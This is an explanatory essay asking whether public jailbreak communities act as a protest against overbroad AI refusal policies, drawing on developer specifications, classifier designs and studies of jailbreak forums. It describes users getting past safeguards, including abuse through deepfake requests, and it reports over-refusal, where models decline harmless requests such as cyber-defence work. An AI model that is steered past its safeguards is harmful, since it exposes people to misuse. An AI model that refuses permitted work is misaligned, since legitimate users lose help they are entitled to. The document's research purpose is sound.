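# Public jailbreak communities as a way of contesting AI refusal policies

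## How AI models come to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that makes it do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests, such as for help building a weapon, and people have looked for wordings that get an answer anyway for about as long as the chatbots have been public. Many publish what they find. Some do it for sport and some want the forbidden material, but others say they are objecting to rules that block too much. If the objectors are right, public jailbreaking works as a rough kind of protest. People break the rules that are too strict, and developers see which rules are being broken and improve them. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what a refusal consists of, because a developer can make mistakes at several points.

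### The written rules

Developers write usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a product, and model specifications, which describe how the model itself should behave. The best-known model specification is the Model Spec, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first published in May 2024. The current version dates from 29 October 2026.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the spec's contents into hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which users and app developers can. A request for help making a bomb falls under a hard rule. Abusive language is only prohibited by default, so the model should normally comply when a user asks to be roasted. Users can therefore lift some apparent restrictions just by asking, which is not a jailbreak.

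This division rests on a ranking of instructions. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher rank. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with its successor and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

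Some of the rules are strict on purpose. The 2025 text forbids the model to give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, even for historical or informational purposes, though the model may describe the drug and its dangers in general terms. The rule on erotica was one level lower and allowed for artistic and scientific contexts, but the model was still supposed to refuse a request for an explicit story about two people on a train. Someone who sees no harm in such a story will call the rule overbroad, meaning that it forbids harmless requests even when the model applies it exactly as written.

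In the same document, OpenAI also marks many refusals as violations because its rules allowed the requests. In one example, a user asks for the phone number of the mayor of Toronto, and the model cites privacy instead of giving the office number. In others, the model refuses to write a flatmate advertisement that rules out parents or a paragraph against conversion therapy. Declining a request that is harmless or that the developer's own rules allow is usually called over-refusal. The term covers both the mayor's number and the train story (if the story is harmless), but OpenAI could fix the first refusal with better training alone, while the second needs a different rule.

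### Training the model to decline

A written rule affects a model's behaviour only through training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the simplest method on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2023. Human raters choose the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushes the model towards the kind of answer they chose. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse.

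Training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests, and that tendency is sometimes wrong. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or teach something unintended, and it never covers every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. If a model has learned to react to alarming words instead of dangerous requests, for example, it will refuse a harmless question that contains those words and answer a harmful one that avoids them. The same defect in training can therefore produce both an over-refusal and a jailbreak, even when the rule itself is sound.

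Refusal has also become less of a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, from August 2025, opens with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person asking might be planning a party, writing a school project or building explosives. Training a model only to answer or refuse handles such dual-use questions badly, because the wording does not reveal the purpose. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a method that focuses on the safety of the answer and trains the model to be as helpful as it safely can. A "refusal" may therefore now be an answer that leaves out the sensitive detail. OpenAI reports that the method improves both safety and helpfulness over refusal-based training.

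### Classifiers and the layers around them

Developers do not rely on the model alone. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as risky. In July 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described in some detail the classifiers that guard its model Claude Fable 5 against misuse in cybersecurity. They sort requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
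- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's systems with permission;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign uses, such as debugging or analysing logs.

Anthropic intends to block every request in the top two categories. It also blocks a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful requests get through.

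Anthropic acknowledges that penetration testing is part of the daily work of security professionals, and that it differs from a crime in who does it and under what authorisation. The company still blocks this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. When the classifier stops an authorised tester, it is working as intended, under a rule that Anthropic knows is too broad for that person.

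Developers can handle a flagged request without simply refusing it. Achin Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that Anthropic sends flagged requests to a weaker model, called a fallback, and that this happens to fewer than 5% of requests. Vetted defenders can use a twin model, Mythos 5, with its full capabilities. This is an example of trusted access, in which a developer loosens safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

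Developers also use other safeguards. Anthropic mentions access controls and offline monitoring, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. A developer's refusal policy consists of its rules and the training and filters that enforce them. It is often hard for outsiders to tell which part of the policy produced a given refusal. OpenAI gives this as one reason for publishing the Spec, since people can compare a behaviour with the public text to tell whether it is "a bug or a feature". The comparison works for the model's behaviour but less well for a classifier, because the Spec describes the model and not the whole product.

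### What counts as a jailbreak

Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and this section uses a similar definition. A jailbreak may unlock only a single minor behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Circumvention is a broader term for getting round a refusal by any means and for any motive.

The definition of a jailbreak can be hard to apply. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that the model had been "liberated". The post included screenshots of answers on subjects including chemistry and explosives, along with what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's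 safeguards. One difficulty is that an answer about chemistry is a jailbreak only if the safeguards should have stopped it, and a screenshot may not be enough to determine that. Anthropic does not try to keep its system prompts secret, and publishes them itself.

Prompt injection is one of three practices that resemble jailbreaking. A third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will obey them. The user is then the victim, whereas in a jailbreak it is the user who tries to get past the model's refusals. The 2025 Model Spec reflects this difference by giving users a good deal of authority and giving web pages and other tool output none. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk from harmful instructions by users or developers.

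Commissioned red teaming can use exactly the same prompts as a jailbreak, but the developer has asked for the attack and receives the results. Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI gave GPT-4 to red teamers months before its release. A bug bounty opens this testing to outsiders and pays them for reporting flaws. Bansal reports that more than 1,000 hours of such testing on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak.

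Someone who downloads a model that never had refusal training, or who has trusted access to one with the blocks lifted, may get the same text as a jailbreaker. But that person has not evaded any safeguards, and the text is not evidence about anyone's refusal policy.

### Evading, reporting and contesting

A person who gets past a refusal may be evading a rule, reporting a flaw or contesting the rule, and people arguing publicly about jailbreaks tend to conflate the three. If the penetration tester rewords her request until Fable 5 helps, finishes the job and tells nobody, she has evaded the rule. If she sends the wording to Anthropic, she has reported a flaw in how the company enforces the rule. If she writes to say that licensed testers should be able to do this work without tricks, she is contesting the rule, which she could have done without getting past it.

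Anthropic takes reports of potential jailbreaks through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and criticism of its safeguards through an email address. The separation makes sense because the two call for opposite responses. A good objection leads to a looser rule, while a good jailbreak report leads to a patch. The patch changes the training or filters so that the jailbreak stops working, and the tester loses access she had.

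A published jailbreak both helps other people evade the rule and alerts the developer to the vulnerability. It may also express a complaint, but only if the author states one or readers can fairly infer one from what the jailbreak unlocks. Even then, the developer can fix the vulnerability and ignore the complaint.

### Altman's explanation

At least one prominent figure in the industry, OpenAI's Sam Altman, has nonetheless supported the idea that jailbreaks carry a useful complaint. Six days after GPT-4's release, Lex Fridman asked him on the Lex Fridman Podcast how OpenAI could prevent jailbreaking. Altman recalled working on jailbreaking the first iPhone when he was young, removing Apple's restrictions on what the phone could run, and found it strange to be on the other side. He said OpenAI wanted users to have a lot of control within "very broad bounds", and that people jailbroke its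 models only because the company had not yet worked out how to give them that control. The better OpenAI solved that problem, he said, the less need there would be for jailbreaking, adding that people didn't jailbreak iPhones that much any more.

This is a conjecture that a chief executive made in conversation, and "the whole reason" is surely too strong. Even on Altman's account, some jailbreaking would persist, because control within broad bounds would not help someone who wants bomb instructions. The iPhone comparison is also weaker than it first sounds. The speakers went on to give two explanations for the decline in iPhone jailbreaking. It had become harder, and owners could now do a lot without it. Only the second explanation supports Altman's point. If a developer tightened its defences and loosened its rules, and jailbreaking then fell, the fall would not show which change had caused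 it.

Still, the remark can be turned into something testable. For jailbreaks to correct overbroad rules, three things have to be true:

1. Circumvention clusters where rules are overbroad.
2. Developers notice the clustering.
3. Developers loosen the rule because of it.

According to a 2026 report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, perfect jailbreak resistance may be impossible. If so, there will be jailbreaks for sensible rules as well as foolish ones, and the existence of a jailbreak is no evidence of whether a rule is too strict. Clusters of jailbreaks around bad rules would be evidence, if people put more effort into reaching the harmless material behind those rules than the harmful material behind good ones. Curiosity and the pleasure of beating a hard target would work against this pattern by drawing people towards whatever the developer guards best.

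Jailbreakers advertise their techniques, but a company can notice a hole in its defences without noticing an objection to its rules. Anthropic's draft scale would grade cybersecurity jailbreaks by how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it becomes a working attack and how easily others could find it. These are reasonable criteria for a security flaw, but they don't measure how many legitimate users wanted what the jailbreak unlocked.

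The hardest thing to establish is whether a jailbreak caused a policy change. OpenAI attributes most changes to its Spec to a mix of public feedback, problems found internally, shifts in wider policy and new capabilities or products. A published jailbreak could count as public feedback, presumably as a failure mode, but so could an ordinary complaint from someone who never bypassed a refusal. When users asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Spec came out, OpenAI recorded the request as support from users and developers and did not mention jailbreaks. A developer that loosens a rule soon after a famous jailbreak may already have been planning to do so. To credit the jailbreak, one would want the developer's own account of the decision, or at least a case where the other explanations fail.

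## Who takes part in public jailbreak communities, and why

Public jailbreaking can help developers find overbroad rules only if a good share of the people doing it want harmless things. Researchers have collected posted prompts, surveyed ordinary chatbot users and interviewed enthusiasts. These methods reach rather different people, and none of the researchers set out to measure protest. There is therefore decent evidence about motives in general but very little about objections to particular rules.

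### Where people post jailbreaks

People began sharing jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By early 2023 Alex Albert was running JailbreakChat, a website that collected them. Fortune (2023) reported that Albert took prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own, and that visitors could submit more and vote on how well each one worked. He also wrote a newsletter, which he said had several thousand followers. Participants at that point included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors.

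Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compiled the most detailed record of the first year in *Do Anything Now*, named after an early and widely copied jailbreak. They gathered prompts that users shared between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 sources: three subreddits (topic forums on Reddit), six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified jailbreaks mostly by users' own labels. On the general ChatGPT subreddit, for example, they took posts tagged "Jailbreak", while on r/ChatGPTJailbreak they treated every post as a candidate. They then reviewed the extracted prompts by hand.

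This produced 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The study's figures add up to 425 from Reddit, 469 from Discord and 509 from the websites, so no platform dominated over the whole year. The sample probably misses the more secretive groups, because the researchers found their Discord servers through a public directory. They looked at the 20 largest servers that matched "ChatGPT" and kept the six with channels for collecting prompts.

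Until September 2023, jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of about 23 days later. From then on, the websites, especially FlowGPT, supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts in the data.

Some Discord users tried to stop jailbreak prompts from spreading. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which users explicitly asked others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. These users were evaders, because they wanted to keep their access.

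Public posts do reach professionals, but these readers seem to be looking mainly for security flaws. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports that a few very active users built collections that model developers drew on, because the companies urgently needed people who could find and close gaps. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who research red teaming, found that many took up the subject after seeing users get round safeguards and share the conversations online. One interviewee said the point was "fixing vulnerabilities after red teaming".

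### A large audience and a small core

Membership figures overstate how many people contribute. When Shen and colleagues collected their data, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but the jailbreak prompts they extracted from it came from only 183 accounts. Across all their sources, 803 accounts had shared jailbreaks, 79% of them exactly one. The researchers concluded that most contributors were amateurs.

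A small group of 28 accounts was much more persistent, refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. The most prolific, a Discord account, posted 36 prompts across three servers in 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts rather than groups of people. The researchers measured how closely the wording of each pair of prompts matched, linked the pairs above a set threshold, and used an algorithm to find densely linked groups. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger ones came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

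Shen and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because users copy and adapt the prompts that work, while the rest disappear. Much of the discussion under the posts was also about whether a prompt worked. If the researchers are right, a jailbreak's popularity is a poor measure of how many people dislike the rule it breaks.

It is even harder to tell from the clusters what people did with the prompts. Many of these jailbreaks are general-purpose, and users add their actual requests afterwards, so the requests never enter the dataset. The researchers tested the prompts with questions written by GPT-4, 30 for each of 13 forbidden scenarios, so the results show what the jailbreaks could unlock but not what users wanted from them. The wording of the prompts gives a few hints: "explicit" is among the most typical words in one large cluster, and prompts in a cluster the researchers labeled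 "Toxic" tell the model to use profanity in every sentence. Sexual fiction and swearing are plausible places to look for overbroad rules, but a few keywords are weak evidence that people were objecting to such rules.

### Ordinary users who meet a refusal

Most people who try to get past a refusal probably never post about it. The best evidence on them is a survey of UK adults that Grosse and Ebert (2025) ran in June and July 2024 and reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They screened a roughly representative sample of 3,270 people and found that 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing careless and incomplete responses from the main survey, they had 906 regular users, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT.

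About 42% of those who answered the question said that a chatbot had refused them at least once. Only these 351 people were asked whether they had tried to make it produce something it had refused. Of them, 231 had tried at least once, which is about 28% of everyone who answered the first question but roughly two in three of those who had been refused. Trying to get around a refusal therefore looks like a fairly normal reaction.

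Grosse and Ebert count all of this as jailbreaking, a definition broad enough to include someone who just rephrased a question. They wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would better describe most cases.

They also asked those who had tried for their reasons:

| Reason | People who gave it | Share of the 231 who tried |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring capabilities and limits | 129 | 56% |
| Entertainment | 121 | 52% |
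| Getting specific information | 120 | 52% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 65 people gave two reasons and 38 gave all three. Men were overrepresented among the jailbreakers, but a regression on age, gender, technical confidence and similar traits did not predict who would try.

The questionnaire had no question about whether people thought the refusal was wrong, so it offers little direct evidence for the protest theory. "Getting specific information" comes closest, but it covers someone with an innocent medical question as well as someone planning a crime. Two respondents added a complaint in their own words. One had been writing a book with a gory scene. The other said the chatbot had "interpreted my input incorrectly" and that the request was innocent. Both sound like over-refusal. The second complaint is about how the model applied a rule, and the first could be about that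 or about the rule itself.

Two of the 231 respondents, under 1%, is not a reliable estimate of how many people object, because the survey listed three reasons to tick and respondents had to volunteer any others. A more generous guess at how many might have had a grievance is the 120 who wanted specific information, though some of them surely had none. The survey also predates OpenAI's move to safe-completions with GPT-5, so people may meet different kinds of refusal now.

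If these users are protesting at all, they are doing it inside their own chats. A developer could learn something about its rules without a public jailbreak community, by counting how often people retry after a refusal and looking at what they asked for.

### What enthusiasts say they want

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They interviewed 28 people by video call. Some worked at Microsoft or Google, and the job titles included penetration tester, game designer, associate professor and "inventory at a weed farm". The researchers asked participants to demonstrate an attack live if they were willing.

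The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what participants say instead of testing a hypothesis. They tagged passages in almost 27 hours of recordings, grouped the tags into categories, and looked for relations between them. They mostly did not count how many people held each view, because they wanted to map the range of views and did not think numbers from such a sample would mean much. They do use "most" and "many" in an approximate numerical sense, with "most" meaning more than 14 people and "many" meaning between seven and 13.

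Most participants jailbroke models for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Curiosity was the other main motive, and one participant described losing an hour or two to questions about whether a model would do something odd. Many also worried about what could go wrong if nobody tested the models in public. Some did this work professionally, and one hoped to be hired for it. Many mentioned the social credit from a popular post.

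All of the interviewees denied wanting to cause harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview. They were also studying people who share their work openly, which probably leaves out most of those with something to hide. Lead author Nanna Inie told PsyPost that the general theory had held up well even as specific attacks became obsolete (Dolan 2025, *LLM red teamers*). That may be true of the strategies, but it is less obvious for the motives, because the interviews took place within about two months of ChatGPT's release, when the activity was a novelty.

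The finished theory does not include protest among the motives, though the interviews touched on it. The researchers' first list of tags includes "censorship" and "unwanted safety", in a group they left uncategorised. The paper does not develop either theme, and the list does not show how many people raised them or what they said.

The participants described games in which the aim was to get a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine, suggest cannibalism, raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Some of these are harmless and some are not, but their shared appeal is that a chatbot is obviously not supposed to say them, so the game works equally well whether the prohibition is sensible or silly.

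The worried participants are also hard to count as contesting refusal policies. One wanted the public to see that, against a clever opponent, "these things will break down immediately", and objected to OpenAI's Sam Altman acting as though he had the technology under control. This criticises the developer's safeguards for being too weak. A company that took it to heart would probably tighten its defences or build less powerful models, and would have no reason to allow more.

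### The case against the rules

Some jailbreakers argue that the rules forbid too much. In the interviews by Inie and colleagues, the clearest argument was about offensive language. One participant said that if a private chatbot says something rude and only the person who provoked it sees the answer, "who cares, right?" The same participant objected when people tricked a chatbot into insulting others on social media, because the victims had not asked for it. Another doubted that people should care whether an AI says racist things, reasoning that people will be racist or not regardless.

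The first of these is an argument about where to draw a line. It implies that a developer should permit abusive language in private chats but forbid it when it is directed at third parties. OpenAI's current default goes partway toward this by letting users ask the model for a roast. Nothing in the interviews shows that jailbreaks influenced that default.

Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who announced that Claude Fable 5 had been "liberated", told VentureBeat in May 2024 that jailbreaks unlock useful things such as humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis. Pliny hoped that jailbreaks would make people realise that filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors", and thought it would most likely be better to remove the models' "chains", partly for the sake of transparency and freedom of information. By December 2025 Pliny was leading BT6, a 28-member collective that the podcast notes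 to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describe as obsessed with "radical transparency and open-source AI security".

This is a political position, and Pliny has held it publicly for some time. It is not very useful as feedback on a refusal policy because it is an objection to filters in general. A developer unwilling to remove every filter would not learn from it which rule to fix. The examples are more useful, because a company can check whether its models refuse harmless medical questions or requests for jokes, and fix the problem if they do.

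Pliny's motives are also mixed, by Pliny's own account. Pliny told VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," and said each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over well-resourced researchers. Enjoying protest is common and not discreditable, but it means that even the best-known objector would have reason to attack a well-designed rule.

### How many posts contest a rule

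No study reports what share of jailbreak posts contest a rule. Shen and colleagues sorted prompts by wording and did not code them for complaints, Grosse and Ebert surveyed users instead of posts, and Inie and colleagues deliberately avoided counting. The existing data show that some people who post object, but they are not good enough to estimate whether the share is closer to 2% or 40%.

Researchers could estimate how common each motive is without much difficulty. They could take a random sample of posts, including the comment threads because a prompt on its own seldom gives the poster's reasons. For each post, they could record whether the poster complains about a refusal, which rule the complaint concerns, and what the poster was trying to obtain. Comparing each request with the developer's published rules would then separate people who wanted something the rules already allowed, people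 who wanted the rules to change, and people who wanted something dangerous.

Even this would not settle whether jailbreaks cluster around overbroad rules. Researchers would also need to know how many people want each kind of forbidden material. If half of all jailbreak posts concern sexual fiction, the rule on sexual fiction might be too strict, or sexual fiction might just be very popular. No study has measured this demand or compared how much effort people put into getting round different rules. Nor has anyone followed a group of jailbreakers to see whether they stop once a developer permits what they were asking for, which would be the most direct test of Altman's theory.

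### Abuse, bans and where members went

Some users gather to break rules that hardly anyone would call overbroad. In December 2025 WIRED found users of r/ChatGPTJailbreak exchanging ways to make Google's Gemini alter the clothing in photographs of women. The Star (2025), a Kenyan news site that summarised the findings, describes one user who posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another user replied with a deepfake. The rule they were breaking protects the woman in the photograph, so they could hardly claim that nobody else was affected. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* comments on a 404 Media report about a similar group on Telegram, which targeted xAI's chatbot, Grok.

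A fringe of participants has commercial motives. Shen and colleagues noticed in 2023 that users had begun to package jailbreak prompts with models and release them as services on websites, and that online communities increasingly served as places to promote them. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that by 2026 criminals could subscribe to a chatbot that resold jailbroken access to Grok. They could also subscribe to an uncensored service that Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) describes as an alternative to jailbreaking. It is not known whether these later services found customers in the hobbyist forums.

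Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak without warning around 18 December 2025. The subreddit had more than 229,000 members by then, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), about 17 times as many as in the 2023 study. The notice that replaced the page cited only Rule 8, which Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, quoting WIRED, calls the "don't break the site" rule.

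Reddit's reason for citing that rule is unclear. A spokesperson told WIRED that Reddit prohibits intimate images of people who have not consented, and the company removed the bikini request and the deepfake after WIRED asked about them. The ban notice did not cite that prohibition, although it would have been an obvious ground. Some users guessed that Reddit was really concerned about its data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI. PiunikaWeb wrote that the major platforms appeared to be coordinating, but offered no evidence beyond the timing.

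The timing was close. On 16 December X had announced new terms of service that would take effect on 15 January 2026. X's summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". Pliny noticed that the full terms were more specific. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compared them with the 2024 terms and found a new clause that counts attempts to bypass the platform's controls as misuse, "including through 'jailbreaking'". Users who break the clause can lose their accounts.

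The clause, as CryptoSlate quotes it, concerns controls on X's own services, which would include Grok. It does not obviously forbid using X to publish a jailbreak of Claude or ChatGPT. The Reddit ban therefore probably hurt the community more, because it closed a forum where people discussed jailbreaks of every company's models.

PiunikaWeb reported that displaced members were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no numbers, and no later study has traced where the 229,000 members went. If many moved to Discord, their posts will be harder for outsiders to find, since joining a server generally requires an invitation. In the 2023 data, jailbreaks that started on Discord took longer to appear elsewhere. Developers may therefore see fewer public complaints and jailbreaks, though their chat logs will still record what people asked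 for and what the models refused.

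## Why safety filters block harmless requests

AI models turn down harmless requests for two reasons. A model may have learned in training to refuse requests whose wording sounds dangerous, which is a mistake its developer would presumably like to fix. Or the developer may have set a safety classifier to block anything slightly suspicious, knowing that most of what it blocks is harmless. The difference matters for jailbreaking as protest because a jailbreak can alert a developer only to a problem it doesn't already know about.

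### Words that sound dangerous

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked four models 25 questions about doing something violent-sounding to a harmless object, such as how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Three of the models refused none of the questions outright, but Alibaba's Qwen2-VL refused 40%.

The researchers think such refusals often come from trigger words, such as "bomb" or "toxic", that a model treats as unsafe regardless of context. They marked the likely trigger in each of their prompts, then used a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a refusal by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The method's results matched the marked words with 82% accuracy.

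People whose work requires alarming language have harmless requests refused more often than most. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, and the figures count vague, generic answers as refusals.

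The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. These rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained such terms, so most of the refused prompts had none, and keyword matching doesn't explain most of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict the refusals statistically. Predictions based on keywords and claims of authorisation were barely better than chance (0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while those based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.83. The researchers infer that the models react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones.

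Explaining the purpose of a request made refusal more likely. Students who said they were authorised, or on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. One of their hypotheses is that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreak attempts, which often include false claims of this kind. If so, earlier jailbreakers have made these models less useful to honest professionals.

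Better training can remove some of these errors without making a model more willing to help with harm. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, with answers that separate the safe reading of each question from the unsafe one. After 1,300 of these examples were added to its training, Llama-3 8B at least partly answered 99% of harmless test prompts, up from 57%. Its safety scores on four sets of harmful prompts stayed level or rose slightly. The gain was smaller on a benchmark built by other researchers, from 45% to 65%, so part of the improvement probably came from training on questions similar to the test.

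Cruder fixes have larger side effects. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the influence of trigger words without retraining the model. The method with the largest side effects raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama-2-13B answered from 87% to 96%, but it also raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 29% to 44%.

### Where to set the threshold

A safety classifier typically scores each request by how risky it looks, and the developer sets the threshold score at which the filter starts blocking. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The filter's detection rate is the share of harmful requests it blocks, its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and its precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful.

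The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the developer can choose between two settings:

| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 990 | 950 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 4,995 |
| Detection rate | 99% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 16% |

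About five in six of the looser filter's blocks are mistakes, as are 98% of the strict filter's, even though both filters sound accurate. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces many mistaken blocks.

The strict filter catches 40 more harmful requests than the looser one and blocks 44,955 more harmless ones, or about 1,124 harmless blocks for each extra catch. The strict filter's overall average is much lower, at about 50 harmless blocks per catch, but it is the wrong number for choosing between the two because it includes the 950 harmful requests that the looser filter would have caught anyway.

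The strict filter is worth having if each extra catch prevents, on average, more harm than blocking about 1,124 harmless requests causes. If each harmless block makes someone spend a minute rewording, an extra catch has to be worth more than roughly 19 hours of people's time. Preventing a ransomware attack on a hospital is worth far more than that, while preventing one rude joke in a private chat is not. But most of the requests a filter catches would never have led to a ransomware attack. If one extra catch in 1,000 prevents an attack, the strict filter is worth having when an attack does more damage than about 19,000 hours of lost time, which a serious one could well do.

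Other facts can shift the break-even point a long way. If harmful requests were ten times as common and the two filters kept the same error rates, the strict filter would block only about 111 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it caught. If attackers can get the same help from an unfiltered model elsewhere, blocking them prevents less harm, and the strict filter is harder to justify. If a weaker model answers blocked requests instead, harmless users lose less, so the developer can accept more false positives.

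A more accurate classifier could catch the same 990 harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones, but building one takes research. A developer with a model to release next month has to choose a threshold for the classifier it already has.

### Anthropic's safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Claude Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, so its filters block even probably harmless requests unless they look very clearly safe. Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available.

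The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only a little more than the classifier would normally allow. If the requests just beyond the boundary are harmless, a small breach exposes harmless material, and an attacker needs a much better jailbreak to reach anything dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic believed that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was a small breach of this kind.

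A closer look at the four classes of cybersecurity request shows where the false positives come from:

| Class | What puts a request there | Further examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Wiping data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Dangerous, but part of professionals' daily work | Developing exploits, assessing industrial control systems | Block all until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
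| Low-risk dual use | Mostly defensive | Testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Installing patches, reverse-engineering malware, responding to an incident | Allow, with some false positives |

Filters can block legitimate users in every row of the table. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use even some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. It prohibits them anyway because real attackers use them so often and the potential harm is high.

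The rule on finding vulnerabilities is less intuitive. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix the rest. The same request can therefore move from the high-risk class to the low-risk one when a competitor releases a better model. A user's objection that the rule is too strict may then become valid, even if the principle behind it stays the same.

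After an outside report of a bypass, Anthropic added a stricter classifier that it said would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. It later loosened some of Fable 5's filters.

This limits what Anthropic can learn from a jailbreak. Suppose someone gets past the classifier, has Fable 5 do some routine defensive work, and publishes the result as proof that the rule is too broad. Anthropic already knew the work was probably harmless, and blocked it partly for that reason, because it wanted the requests at the edge of the blocked area to be harmless ones. It learns from the post that the filter has a gap, but nothing new about the rule. Anthropic may not know how many people gave up on legitimate work because of the margin and how much they lost as a result, which is roughly *c* in the example above. A successful jailbreak is poor evidence of this because it comes from someone who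 didn't give up.

Some refusals come from training errors that the developer may not know about until somebody points them out, with or without a jailbreak. For example, a model might refuse questions about Christmas lights.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting the refusals. The result depends heavily on how they choose the prompts. For FalseReject, Zhang and colleagues had one AI model try to write such prompts while another judged whether they were actually unsafe. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a pool refused it and a final automated check found it harmless. This produced 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, including about 1,100 test prompts that people had checked.

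In a test of 29 models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size. A Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 78%, and one with 405 billion complied with 56%.

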